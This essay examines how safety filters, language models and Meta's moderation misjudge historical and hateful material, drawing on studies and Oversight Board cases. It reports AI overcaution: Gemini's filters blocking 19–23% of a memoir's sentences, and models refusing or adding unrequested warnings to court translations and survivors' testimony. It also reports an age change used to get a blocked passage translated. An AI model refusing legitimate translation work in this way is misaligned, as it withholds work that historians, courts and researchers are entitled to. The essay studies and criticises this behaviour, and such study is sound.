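Keeping the text therefore postpones the decision about harmful output until somebody builds or releases a model. That is reasonable if whoever makes the decision knows who the users will be, but it fails if a later developer downloads the books and ignores the warning.

Harvard's format could support a compromise between the two policies. It attaches information to each paragraph, such as its language and whether it appears elsewhere. Someone could add a toxicity score or a historical note, much as Europeana's tool annotates catalogue entries, and each user could decide which paragraphs to leave out.

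### Warning archivists before they read

The French archive IMEC, which preserves the papers of writers and publishers, wanted a hate speech detector for a different purpose. Its staff sort through computer files left by contemporary writers, including private letters and diaries, and can come across abuse unexpectedly. Giguet (2025), in *IANEC*, describes an attempt to reduce the psychological shock by alerting them first.

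According to Giguet, what the public may read depends on law, ethics and the contract with the donor, and archivists are best placed to judge it. The detector would not be used to make that decision. An archivist who opened Cartwright's report would know to expect racism and could still keep it available to researchers. If the detector flagged the historian's summary by mistake, the archivist would lose a few minutes.

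This policy limits the harm from errors, but it needs a person to read each flagged document, which is feasible for one writer's hard drive but not for two trillion tokens. A missed document would also expose someone to the shock that the warning was meant to prevent, and a false sense of safety might make it worse. The warning would help the archivist, but it might not help a researcher who opens the file ten years later unless the archive kept it with the document.

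The choice of categories could cause false alarms too. The project's 11 categories included insults, racism, sexism and threats, but also "religion" and "politics". A detector that treated those two subjects as sensitive in themselves could flag much of many writers' work. The categories overlapped on purpose, which was meant to catch remarks that did not fit neatly into one.

The team adapted two language models, one French and one multilingual. They had too few examples, so they added machine-translated texts and had language models write more for the rarest categories. Giguet reports that the project still did not produce a usable detector because there was too little training data, so IMEC's archivists still have to find such passages by reading.

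## A prisoner of war's memoir blocked during translation

Historians who translate with a language model may get back a text with sentences missing because a safety filter blocked them. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, measured how often this happened with the memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman soldier who spent 11 years as a prisoner of war in Austria. The memoir, which he finished in 1724, describes battles, beatings, sexual assault and love affairs.

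The memoir is in Ottoman Turkish, the written language of the Ottoman Empire, which native speakers of modern Turkish cannot readily understand. Tekgürler knew of no translation program built for Ottoman Turkish, and general language models did better than a program designed for modern Turkish. On BLEU, which compares a translation's wording with a published one and gives 100 for a perfect match, Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 9.3 and the Turkish program 2.8. Both scores are low, but Tekgürler found Gemini's output acceptable as a first draft.

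### One sentence per request

Tekgürler used a program to match sentences from a published copy of the Ottoman text in Latin letters with those of an English translation. Removing the sentences without a match left 755. Tekgürler asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate each one separately into English, and it returned no translation for 208. Models sometimes fail for no clear reason, so Tekgürler sent those 208 again, and Gemini translated 34 of them. Tekgürler counted the other 174 as blocked, then repeated the procedure with a German translation from 1954.

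| | Ottoman Turkish | German |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences sent | 755 | 1,699 |
| Untranslated after the first pass | 208 (28%) | 363 (21%) |
| Blocked after the second pass | 174 (23%) | 327 (19%) |
| Hate speech among the reasons | 58 | 74 |
| Harassment among the reasons | 130 | 184 |
| Sexually explicit content among the reasons | 50 | 138 |
| Dangerous content among the reasons | 41 | 79 |

(The last four rows add up the paper's counts for each combination of reasons. A sentence blocked for several reasons appears in several rows.)

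The filter is separate from the model that translates. Google's *Safety and content filters* defines hate speech as negative or harmful comments about people's identity, and harassment as threatening or abusive comments aimed at an individual. Sexually explicit content includes any reference to sexual acts, and dangerous content promotes or enables harmful activities. For each category, the filter scores both the probability that the text is harmful and the severity of the harm. By default, it blocks the text if either score reaches the threshold.

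A passage can therefore be blocked even when its severity scores are low. In one blocked sentence, Osman Agha reports that Austrian officers shot some of their own soldiers for murdering and robbing Muslims, but that the others kept doing it. The sentence's severity scores were 0.28 for harassment and 0.36 for hate speech, but both probability scores were above 0.6.

The paper's abstract says the filter flagged between 14% and 23% of the manuscript. The higher figure is the Ottoman result, but nothing in the paper yields the lower one. Tekgürler may have divided the 327 blocked German sentences by all 2,191 sentences of the English translation, which gives 14.9%, and rounded down. The paper also rounds 208 out of 755 (27.5%) down to 27%. But Gemini received only 1,699 German sentences, so the correct rate for the German version is 19%.

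### Unfamiliar language or violent content

The events in the memoir probably explain most of the blocks. Ottoman Turkish is rare in training text, so the filter might have reacted to the language itself, as classifiers trained on the modern web seem to do with old prose. But German is very common online, so if unfamiliar language had caused most of the blocks, the German version should have come through almost complete. The filter still blocked 19% of it. The blocks in the Ottoman text also match the events. Blocks for sexual content cluster where Osman Agha grows close to an Austrian noblewoman, and those that combine hate speech, harassment and dangerous content are more common around his capture and escape.

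However, the 23% and 19% are not directly comparable. The full Ottoman text has 1,095 sentences and the German one 2,101, so an Ottoman sentence covers about twice as much of the story and has more chances to set off the filter. The matching program may also have discarded different parts of each version. Tekgürler describes the reasons for blocking as broadly similar in the two languages, but sexual content was among the reasons for 42% of the German blocks and 29% of the Ottoman ones.

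The paper does not report whether the filter blocked the same passages in both languages, which would have been a better test. Testing an uneventful Ottoman text, such as a tax register, would also have helped. If the filter had passed nearly all of it, Tekgürler could have ruled out the language as a general cause.

The language probably did matter in at least one case. The only sentence blocked under all four categories describes how a man beat Osman Agha and sent him to a blacksmith's workshop to be shackled. The Ottoman word for a workshop, "kerhâne", means a brothel in modern Turkish. Tekgürler believes this is why the filter rated the sentence as sexually explicit, with a severity of 0.64. With the filter off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge".

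This explanation holds only if the filter reacted to the Ottoman sentence and not to Gemini's English translation, where the ambiguity would have disappeared. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* says that the filters check both prompts and responses, so either text could have triggered the block. Tekgürler could have tested this by replacing "kerhâne" with another word for a workshop and sending the sentence again.

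The target language can also affect whether a filter blocks a translation. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, which left 0.55% and 0.12% of ordinary test translations blank. A filter blocked the Czech translation of "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" but not the Polish one.

Sending one sentence at a time may have caused more blocks, because the filter received no indication that each sentence came from a 300-year-old memoir. Longer passages would supply some of that context, but one sensitive sentence could then get the whole passage blocked. If 19% of sentences would be blocked on their own and these were scattered at random, 65% of five-sentence passages would contain at least one (1 − 0.81⁵). The true share would be lower because the blocked sentences cluster. Tekgürler did not test longer passages, so it is unclear whether they would reduce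 blocking overall.

### An error of unknown origin

Tekgürler's study shows that a filter blocked legitimate historical text. It cannot show whether people had mislabelled similar texts when Google built the filter, because Tekgürler did not observe any human raters. Tekgürler notes that Google has published few examples of what belongs in each category.

The definitions could also be too broad. In another blocked sentence, Osman Agha accuses a man of raping a young woman, who now fears she is pregnant. The filter rated it as sexually explicit, with a severity of 0.87. Tekgürler objects that sexual assault is not sexually explicit content. But Google's current definition covers any reference to a sexual act, so a rater who understood the sentence could still have applied the label. Teaching that rater more history would not help. Google would need to change the definition or stop using it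 to block translations, since translating an accusation is much like quoting it. The sentence about the Austrian officers is different because it fits neither the definition of hate speech nor that of harassment.

Blocked sentences are also easy to overlook. A bad translation often looks wrong, but a program written to skip errors will move on to the next sentence without alerting the reader. Tekgürler warns that this could happen to war victims' testimony in legal proceedings, where the missing sentence might be the most important one.

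### Filter settings since Gemini 1.5

Google has since changed the default filter setting. In an earlier version of Google's documentation, the default was "Block some", which blocks text with a medium or high probability of harm. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. A current Gemini model would probably block far fewer of the memoir's sentences, though nobody seems to have published a test of this. Developers can still turn the filters on in their own applications, and their users may not know.

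Google does not let anyone turn off its protections for children. One passage in the memoir describes a 15-year-old girl in sexual terms, and Gemini 1.5 would not translate it even with the adjustable filters off. It translated the passage after Tekgürler changed her age to 20. A company has good reason to block sexual writing about children, even in a historical source. But the same protections also blocked a test sentence in which a 15-year-old girl says that she was sexually assaulted.

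### Refusals by the models themselves

Even with every adjustable filter off, a model may decline a request because its developers trained it to avoid harmful content. Studies from 2026 show that this problem persists but varies greatly between models. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested five models on translating and summarising rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use similar models for this work.

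The researchers searched the rulings for words on the Shutterstock list that C4's creators used to discard web pages, and kept the 100 most severe passages. Most concerned sexual offences or child abuse. The researchers prepared each passage in four languages and sent every request three times.

| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a warning to the summary | Added a warning to the translation |
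|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma 4, a Google model, almost never refused, but it added a warning to about a quarter of its translations. Court staff could take such a warning as an attempt to influence their view of the case. In a translated memoir, a reader might mistake it for the writer's own comment.

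The output language affected refusals here too. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of those into German, although the passages had the same content. About 27% of the variation in refusals was random, so the same request could be refused once and succeed the next time. Tekgürler's second pass is therefore a sensible precaution for anyone translating an archive.

Explaining the purpose of the work helped, but a longer explanation was not always better. In a smaller test, a single sentence identifying the court halved Llama's refusals, while a longer prompt explicitly permitting sensitive content reduced them only moderately. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), however, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B refused more often when given translation guidelines, up to 8% of requests on two sets of online posts. The guidelines included an instruction to preserve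 profanity, which probably made the requests look more suspicious. Training may work better than instructions for this model, which refused less often after extra training on translation in *Translate, then Detect* (2025).

Small models did much worse with survivors' testimony. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two Llama models, with one billion and eight billion parameters, to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, most often because of graphic descriptions of violence. They almost always refused requests that contained a racial slur, although the men were not using it as an insult. The three Black women who analysed the same interviews by hand had no difficulty with the men's language.

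The refusals were hard to detect from the results because the best run of each model still found all 11 main themes the women had identified. But those runs produced about 3,000 and 7,000 themes, which made some matches likely, and nobody knows what else the refused passages contained. The models date from 2024, and the researchers chose small ones because many community organisations cannot afford larger ones.

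Some subjects lead to more refusals than others. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts politely. Depending on the model and the dataset, between 3% and 32% of the answers were refusals or contained unnecessary moralising. The researchers divided each subject's share of these answers by its share of all the posts, so a score above 1 means the subject was overrepresented. Nationality scored 1.63 and religion 1.49, and both are hard to avoid in a memoir of a war between Ottomans and Austrians.

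Larger commercial models refuse neutral text much less often. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. They repeated the test every two weeks and found that the results could change without notice. In September 2025, for example, GPT-5 began refusing passages about abortion medication. A historian translating a long archive over several months could therefore find that a model refuses passages it would have accepted earlier.

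Transcription is harder to assess. American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, greatly changed what documentary editors could expect from automatic transcription of handwritten records. But no one appears to have published a count of how often it or any newer model refuses to transcribe a violent or racist document.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro often translated harmful text when asked. They argue that a model should stop, as a professional translator would on finding instructions for making weapons. That is reasonable for a weapons manual, but a model that applied the same rule to every violent text would also refuse to translate Osman Agha's account of his captivity.

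## Facebook and Instagram: memorials flagged, denial and coded insults missed

In April 2024, Facebook told the museum at the former Auschwitz concentration camp that 21 of its posts about victims broke rules, including those on nudity, harassment, hate speech and incitement. Outsiders could see which posts were affected but not what had gone wrong, as with the blocked sentences of Osman Agha's memoir.

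### The notices to the Auschwitz Museum

For years, the museum had posted photographs and short biographies of people who died in the camp. According to Notes from Poland (2024), the notices said that Facebook had moved the posts lower in the news feed, where fewer people would see them. The Telegraph's *Facebook wrongly labels photographs of Auschwitz victims as showing ‘bullying’ and ‘nudity’* (2024) reports that Facebook flagged a post about Ida Mullerová, a Czech Jewish woman, for sexual solicitation. It flagged another about Marie Sachnowitz, a Norwegian Jewish woman whom the Nazis murdered in a gas chamber, for nudity and sexual activity, and a photograph of Berek Anataba, a Polish Jewish man, for bullying.

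The museum said that it had appealed immediately but that Facebook had reinstated only a fraction of the posts. It also said Facebook had removed a post about Jewish children from an orphanage in Izieu, France, and had given the museum no way to contest the removal. Facebook's owner, Meta, apologised but gave a different account. It said that it had sent the notices by mistake and that the posts broke no rules and had never moved down the feed. It admitted deleting the image of the orphans by mistake and restored it.

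The museum probably could not check where its posts appeared in other people's feeds, so the notices may have been its only evidence. That would explain most of the disagreement, but Meta did not say what it had reinstated if the posts had never moved.

Meta also did not say whether software or a person had made the error. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, blamed automatic moderation. The OECD's *Facebook AI Moderation Wrongly Censors Auschwitz Memorial Posts*, an entry in a catalogue of AI incidents, says an AI system flagged and removed all 21 posts, but that text is labelled as machine-generated. Meta confirmed neither the cause nor the removals.

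Software seems the more likely cause, since the 21 notices cited several unrelated rules and appeared together after years without trouble. A classifier may have misjudged the photographs, or the program that sends notices may have malfunctioned. A malfunction would fit Meta's account but would not explain why the image of the orphans disappeared.

The incident is weak evidence about raters who lack historical knowledge. Someone who had never heard of Auschwitz might mistake an account of a murder for a threat, but would be unlikely to mistake a victim's portrait and biography for sexual solicitation.

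### A cartoon that denied the Holocaust

Human reviewers wrongly cleared an Instagram post that denied the Holocaust (a false negative). The case went to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not.

The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) describes a post that showed the children's cartoon character Squidward with a speech bubble headed "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". The text used supposed population figures to argue that six million Jews could not have died. It also claimed that the chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war and that leaders of the time had not acknowledged the Holocaust in their memoirs. According to Meta, the post contained no additional hate speech, so a reviewer had to recognise the "facts" as false or know that deniers often repeat them.

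Users reported the post six times after it appeared in September 2020. Automated systems handled four reports, either classifying the post as harmless or closing the report under a policy Meta had introduced to reduce its reviewers' workload during the pandemic. Human reviewers handled the other two, in October 2020 and May 2023, and left the post up both times. The user who made the 2023 report appealed, but an automated system closed the appeal. Meta removed the post only after the Board selected the case.

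Only the 2023 review was clearly wrong under Meta's own reading of its rules. Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial on 12 October 2020, five days after the earlier review, and told the Board that it would not have removed such a post before then. The Board disagreed because an existing rule already forbade mocking victims of hate crimes.

It is not known why the 2023 reviewer left the post up, because Meta did not require reviewers to record their reasons for such decisions. The reviewer may have believed the figures, taken the cartoon for satire or hurried. The person who posted it later told the Board that it was a parody of the far right. The Board found no sign of this in the post and noted that the person had defended its claims as "real history" in the comments.

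### What the label "hate speech" hides

When reviewers removed a post that denied the Holocaust, they could record only that it was hate speech. Meta therefore had no data to give the Board on how accurately it enforced its ban on Holocaust denial.

Such a broad label can hide a large rise in missed Holocaust denial. In an invented example, reviewers judge 10,000 posts in a month, 100 of which deny the Holocaust. They miss 40 of those and misjudge 5% of the other 9,900, so their overall accuracy is 94.65%. The next month, with the same mix of posts, they miss 80 of the 100 and again misjudge 5% of the rest. The number of missed denials has doubled, but overall accuracy falls only to 94.25%.

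False positives are just as hard to find. If a reviewer removed a museum's post for quoting a denier, the removal would be recorded as "hate speech", the same as if the denier had posted it. Someone would have to search the removed posts by hand to learn whether reviewers were misreading history. The Board therefore asked Meta to label mistaken removals in this area too.

Meta replied in *Holocaust Denial Post* that it gives all harmful stereotypes the same label because this improves its classifiers. That is plausible, since a classifier needs many examples and any one stereotype may be rare. But reviewers could record the specific stereotype, and Meta could easily combine the labels before training. It then wouldn't have to reread the posts to tell the stereotypes apart later.

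Meta agreed to measure its accuracy on Holocaust denial in selected markets and to give the results to the Board, but not to publish them.

### An artwork named after a slogan

The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* is about a false positive from 2021. An Indigenous North American artist posted a photograph of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells that records stories and agreements. The belt was titled "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man". Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Native American children, had used the phrase to sum up a policy of forced assimilation.

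The belt depicted events at Kamloops, a former residential school in Canada. Three months earlier, a First Nation had announced the discovery of unmarked graves there. The artist explained each image, apologised for any pain caused to survivors and said the only purpose was to raise awareness of "this horrific story".

The next day, a classifier flagged the post as possible hate speech, with low confidence. Another classifier predicted that many people might see it, so Meta's system sent it to a human reviewer, who removed it. The artist appealed, and a different reviewer also judged it hate speech. No user had reported the post. Meta restored it after the Board selected the case, but took more than a month to tell the artist.

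Human reviewers were supposed to catch the classifier's mistakes, but both reviewers in this case confirmed a doubtful flag. They worked in the Asia-Pacific region, and the Board thought they might have known little about the oppression of Indigenous people in North America. Meta replied that the reviewers did not need to know the history because the artist had stated the purpose of the post. The Board agreed that the purpose was clear from the post, and said the quotation marks around the title should have made a reviewer look more closely.

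Historical knowledge would still have made the decision easier. A reviewer who recognised Pratt's slogan would have known immediately that the title was a quotation. Anyone else had to work this out from the rest of the post, and the guidance was to remove hate speech if the user's intention was unclear. Under the same guidance, a statement of good intentions was not always enough. That caution is sensible, since people do use quotation to disguise hate speech, but it may have led these reviewers to discount the artist's explanation.

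Two decisions are not enough to show that the reviewers' location caused the error. Meta could not tell the Board whether reviewers were less accurate on posts from outside their region, and it did not record the reviewers' reasons.

### Forty decisions about rats and a tractor

The reviewers in the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* case all spoke the language of the post, but they still left up an attack on an ethnic group. In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited version of Disney's "The Pied Piper" in which rats take over the Croatian city of Knin and persecute its people. A piper from the village of Čavoglave then lures the rats into a tractor, they vanish forever, and everyone else lives happily.

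The video never mentions Serbs. During the war that followed Croatia's 1991 declaration of independence, Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state, and many Croats were driven from the city. Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in Operation Storm, and some of the Serbs who fled left on tractors. Čavoglave is the home village of a singer known for an anti-Serb war song. The rats sing about Momčilo Dujić, a Serbian priest who led fighters in the Second World War. A viewer who recognised these references would understand that the cartoon compared Serbs to rats and celebrated their expulsion.

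The post received more than 380,000 views, and users reported it 397 times. Meta counted about 40 human decisions, most of them on appeal, and every one left the post up. The Board's summary refers to about 40 moderators, but one person may have made several of the decisions. After enough reviewers had judged the post harmless, an automated system began to reject new reports without another review. No reviewer escalated the post to Meta's specialist teams.

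Those specialists examined the post only after the Board chose the case, in January 2022. They decided that it broke the spirit of the hate speech policy but not its wording, and removed it. While preparing its explanation for the Board, Meta concluded that the post had broken the wording too.

It is unlikely that so many Croatian speakers failed to recognise the references, which commenters and many of the people who reported the post had understood. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of going the other way, the chance of 40 in a row leaving the post up would be 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. The decisions probably had a common cause. (The Board chose the post partly because so many reviews had failed, so this calculation overstates how surprising the result is.)

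The most likely cause is that Meta told reviewers to apply the wording of the policy and not to consider intent. The Board inferred that reviewers thought they needed an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Meta's own specialists at first read the policy in much the same way, so even a reviewer who knew the war well and understood every reference could have left the post up.

### Flags, runes and an old photograph

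Meta later added a sentence to its rules saying it may remove "ambiguous or implicit language" if the context makes the meaning clear. But in the Oversight Board's *Posts Displaying South Africa's Apartheid-Era Flag* (2025), the company again told the Board that reviewers handling posts in large numbers needed a direct and explicit attack before acting on a post, which the Board noted contradicted the added sentence.

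That case concerned two Facebook posts from before South Africa's 2024 election. The first showed a white soldier with the country's old flag and asked people to share it if they had "served under this flag". The second combined the flag with scenes of segregated life, called them the "good old days" and invited readers to "read between the lines". It included an "OK" hand emoji, which white supremacists sometimes use as a coded sign. Reviewers left both posts up, although 184 users reported the second.

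Meta's guidance gave reviewers little help with apartheid. It named Nazism, white supremacy, white nationalism and white separatism as hateful ideologies, and its examples included "white supremacy is the right thing". Meta said it would usually remove "apartheid was wonderful", but the guidance did not include that example. A reviewer who knew only the examples might not have connected white separatism with a flag and an ice cream seller.

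The Board members disagreed too, although they had consulted experts and received 299 public comments. They all found that both posts broke the rule on hateful ideologies, but a majority upheld Meta's decision to leave them up because it considered imminent violence or discrimination unlikely. A minority considered the flag a direct symbol of racial exclusion and wanted both posts removed. They disagreed about how to interpret Meta's rules and when harm justifies removal, so more facts about apartheid would probably not have settled the matter.

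Older symbols create a different problem because they can have both hateful and harmless uses. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) describes three lists that Meta keeps of symbols linked to banned groups and ideologies. The first is a very short list of notorious symbols, and the second is a much longer list of symbols used mostly in connection with those groups. Reviewers normally remove posts containing symbols from either list unless the post clearly discusses or condemns them. The third list contains a few symbols with common harmless uses, and only specialists judge posts that contain them.

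The kolovrat, a form of swastika used by neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans, is on the longer list. A museum that posted an uncaptioned picture of an object bearing one could therefore have the post removed. The Odal rune, which is on the specialists' list, belongs to an alphabet used across much of Europe before the Nazis adopted the rune as a symbol.

The Board agreed with Meta's removal of a post that combined the Odal rune with a swastika necklace, a rifle and the slogan "Defend Europe". It also agreed that an artist could sell drawings of the rune, although the caption described the rune's early history and omitted its Nazi use. Such an omission can be innocent or an attempt to make a symbol respectable again, and the Board found too little in the post to assume the latter. A majority supported removing a post that combined a kolovrat with the words "Slavic Army", while a minority objected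 to treating Slavic pride as white nationalism.

The newest case about historical imagery is still undecided. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026), announced on 2 December, describes an Instagram account whose profile picture was a historic photograph of Romanian leaders. Horia Sima of the fascist Iron Guard and the wartime dictator Ion Antonescu are saluting in front of a banner of the Guard's founder. The account's name contained a racial slur and a reference to Jewish people.

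After two users reported the account, a human reviewer judged that the picture broke the rules, and Meta disabled the account. The slur makes it unlikely that the account's user had an innocent interest in Romanian history. But Meta also said it would have removed the photograph if someone had shared it as a standalone post. A historian who shared it would presumably need a caption that made the purpose clear.

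### What the Board asked for

The table lists some of the Board's requests and Meta's responses. The responses about symbols come from Meta's *Posts Displaying South Africa’s Apartheid-Era Flag* (2024, updated June 2025) and *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025).

| Case | Request | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Knin cartoon | State that implicit references to a group count | Added a sentence on implicit language to its rules |
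| Holocaust denial | Measure accuracy on denial separately | Promised the Board an analysis of selected markets |
| Holocaust denial | Confirm the end of pandemic-era automation | Said that it no longer used automation for that purpose |
| Apartheid-era flag | Give reviewers more examples from around the world | Agreed |
| Apartheid-era flag | Name apartheid as a hateful ideology | Agreed only to study how people use the word |
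| Symbols | Publish the internal definition of a "reference" | Agreed to update its public rules |
| Symbols | Audit the lists regularly | Agreed to assess whether this was feasible |
| Symbols | Detect sudden rises in mistaken removals | Cited an existing system for stored images and videos, and agreed to consider more guidance |

After the wampum belt case, the Board also asked Meta to test whether reviewers are more accurate on posts from their own region. Regional knowledge might have kept the artwork from being removed, much as local experts in Chicago recognised signs that students missed. But the Knin reviewers probably had that knowledge and still left the cartoon up, so a platform that hires regional experts also has to let them act on what a reference means.

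Escalation could help because specialists have more time and can consider intent. But it depends on an ordinary reviewer noticing that a post is difficult, and none did with the Knin cartoon. Meta told reviewers to escalate "trending" content but gave them no clear threshold. It also automatically rejected repeated reports, which may have kept reviewers from seeing how many people had complained. A simple remedy would be to send a post to specialists once it has received a certain number of reports, even if every reviewer has called it harmless.

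When a user appealed, Meta did not tell the next reviewer that the case was an appeal, because it feared this would bias the review. The Board suggested an experiment to test whether reviewers would be more careful if they knew.

Both could be right. Suppose Meta receives 1,000 appeals, and the original decision was wrong in 100 of them. Reviewers who don't know they are handling appeals correct 50 of the errors and wrongly reverse 45 of the 900 sound decisions, leaving 95 wrong decisions. Reviewers who do know correct 70 errors but wrongly reverse 135 sound decisions, leaving 165. These numbers are invented, but they show why the experiment would need to count both correct and mistaken reversals.

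### Fewer searches and fewer human reviewers

In January 2025, Meta stopped actively searching for many kinds of hateful content and began to rely more on user reports. Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, told an Australian royal commission in July 2026 that the old approach had removed too much, including posts in which Jewish people spoke out against antisemitism, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

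The change might have protected the wampum belt post, which a classifier had found and no user had reported. It would not have corrected the decisions on the Knin cartoon or the Holocaust denial post, because users reported both and reviewers left them up.

Meta acted on 5.8 million hateful items on Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79%. Good could not explain the fall. It may partly reflect fewer wrongful removals and partly hatred that nobody reported, but the totals do not separate the two. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, found that Instagram failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content that its researchers reported. That supports the view that Meta now misses a lot, although the group chose and judged the posts itself.

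Language models now also do much of the reviewers' work. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The planned figure of more than 90% applies only to certain content formats, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

By November, some Meta employees were complaining that the models missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports that they think users now have a harder time getting such mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a report that some moderation teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff.

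Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. If people were wrong 5% of the time, the systems would be wrong about 4.4% of the time. That would be a real improvement across billions of posts, but Meta's statement included no separate figure for Holocaust denial or quoted slogans.

The systems may also have learned the reviewers' mistakes. *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (RedUSERS, 2026) reports that Meta trained its own moderation model on human moderators' decisions. If the training data included the decisions on the Knin cartoon without Meta's later correction, the model would have been trained on about 40 examples in which the cartoon was labeled harmless.
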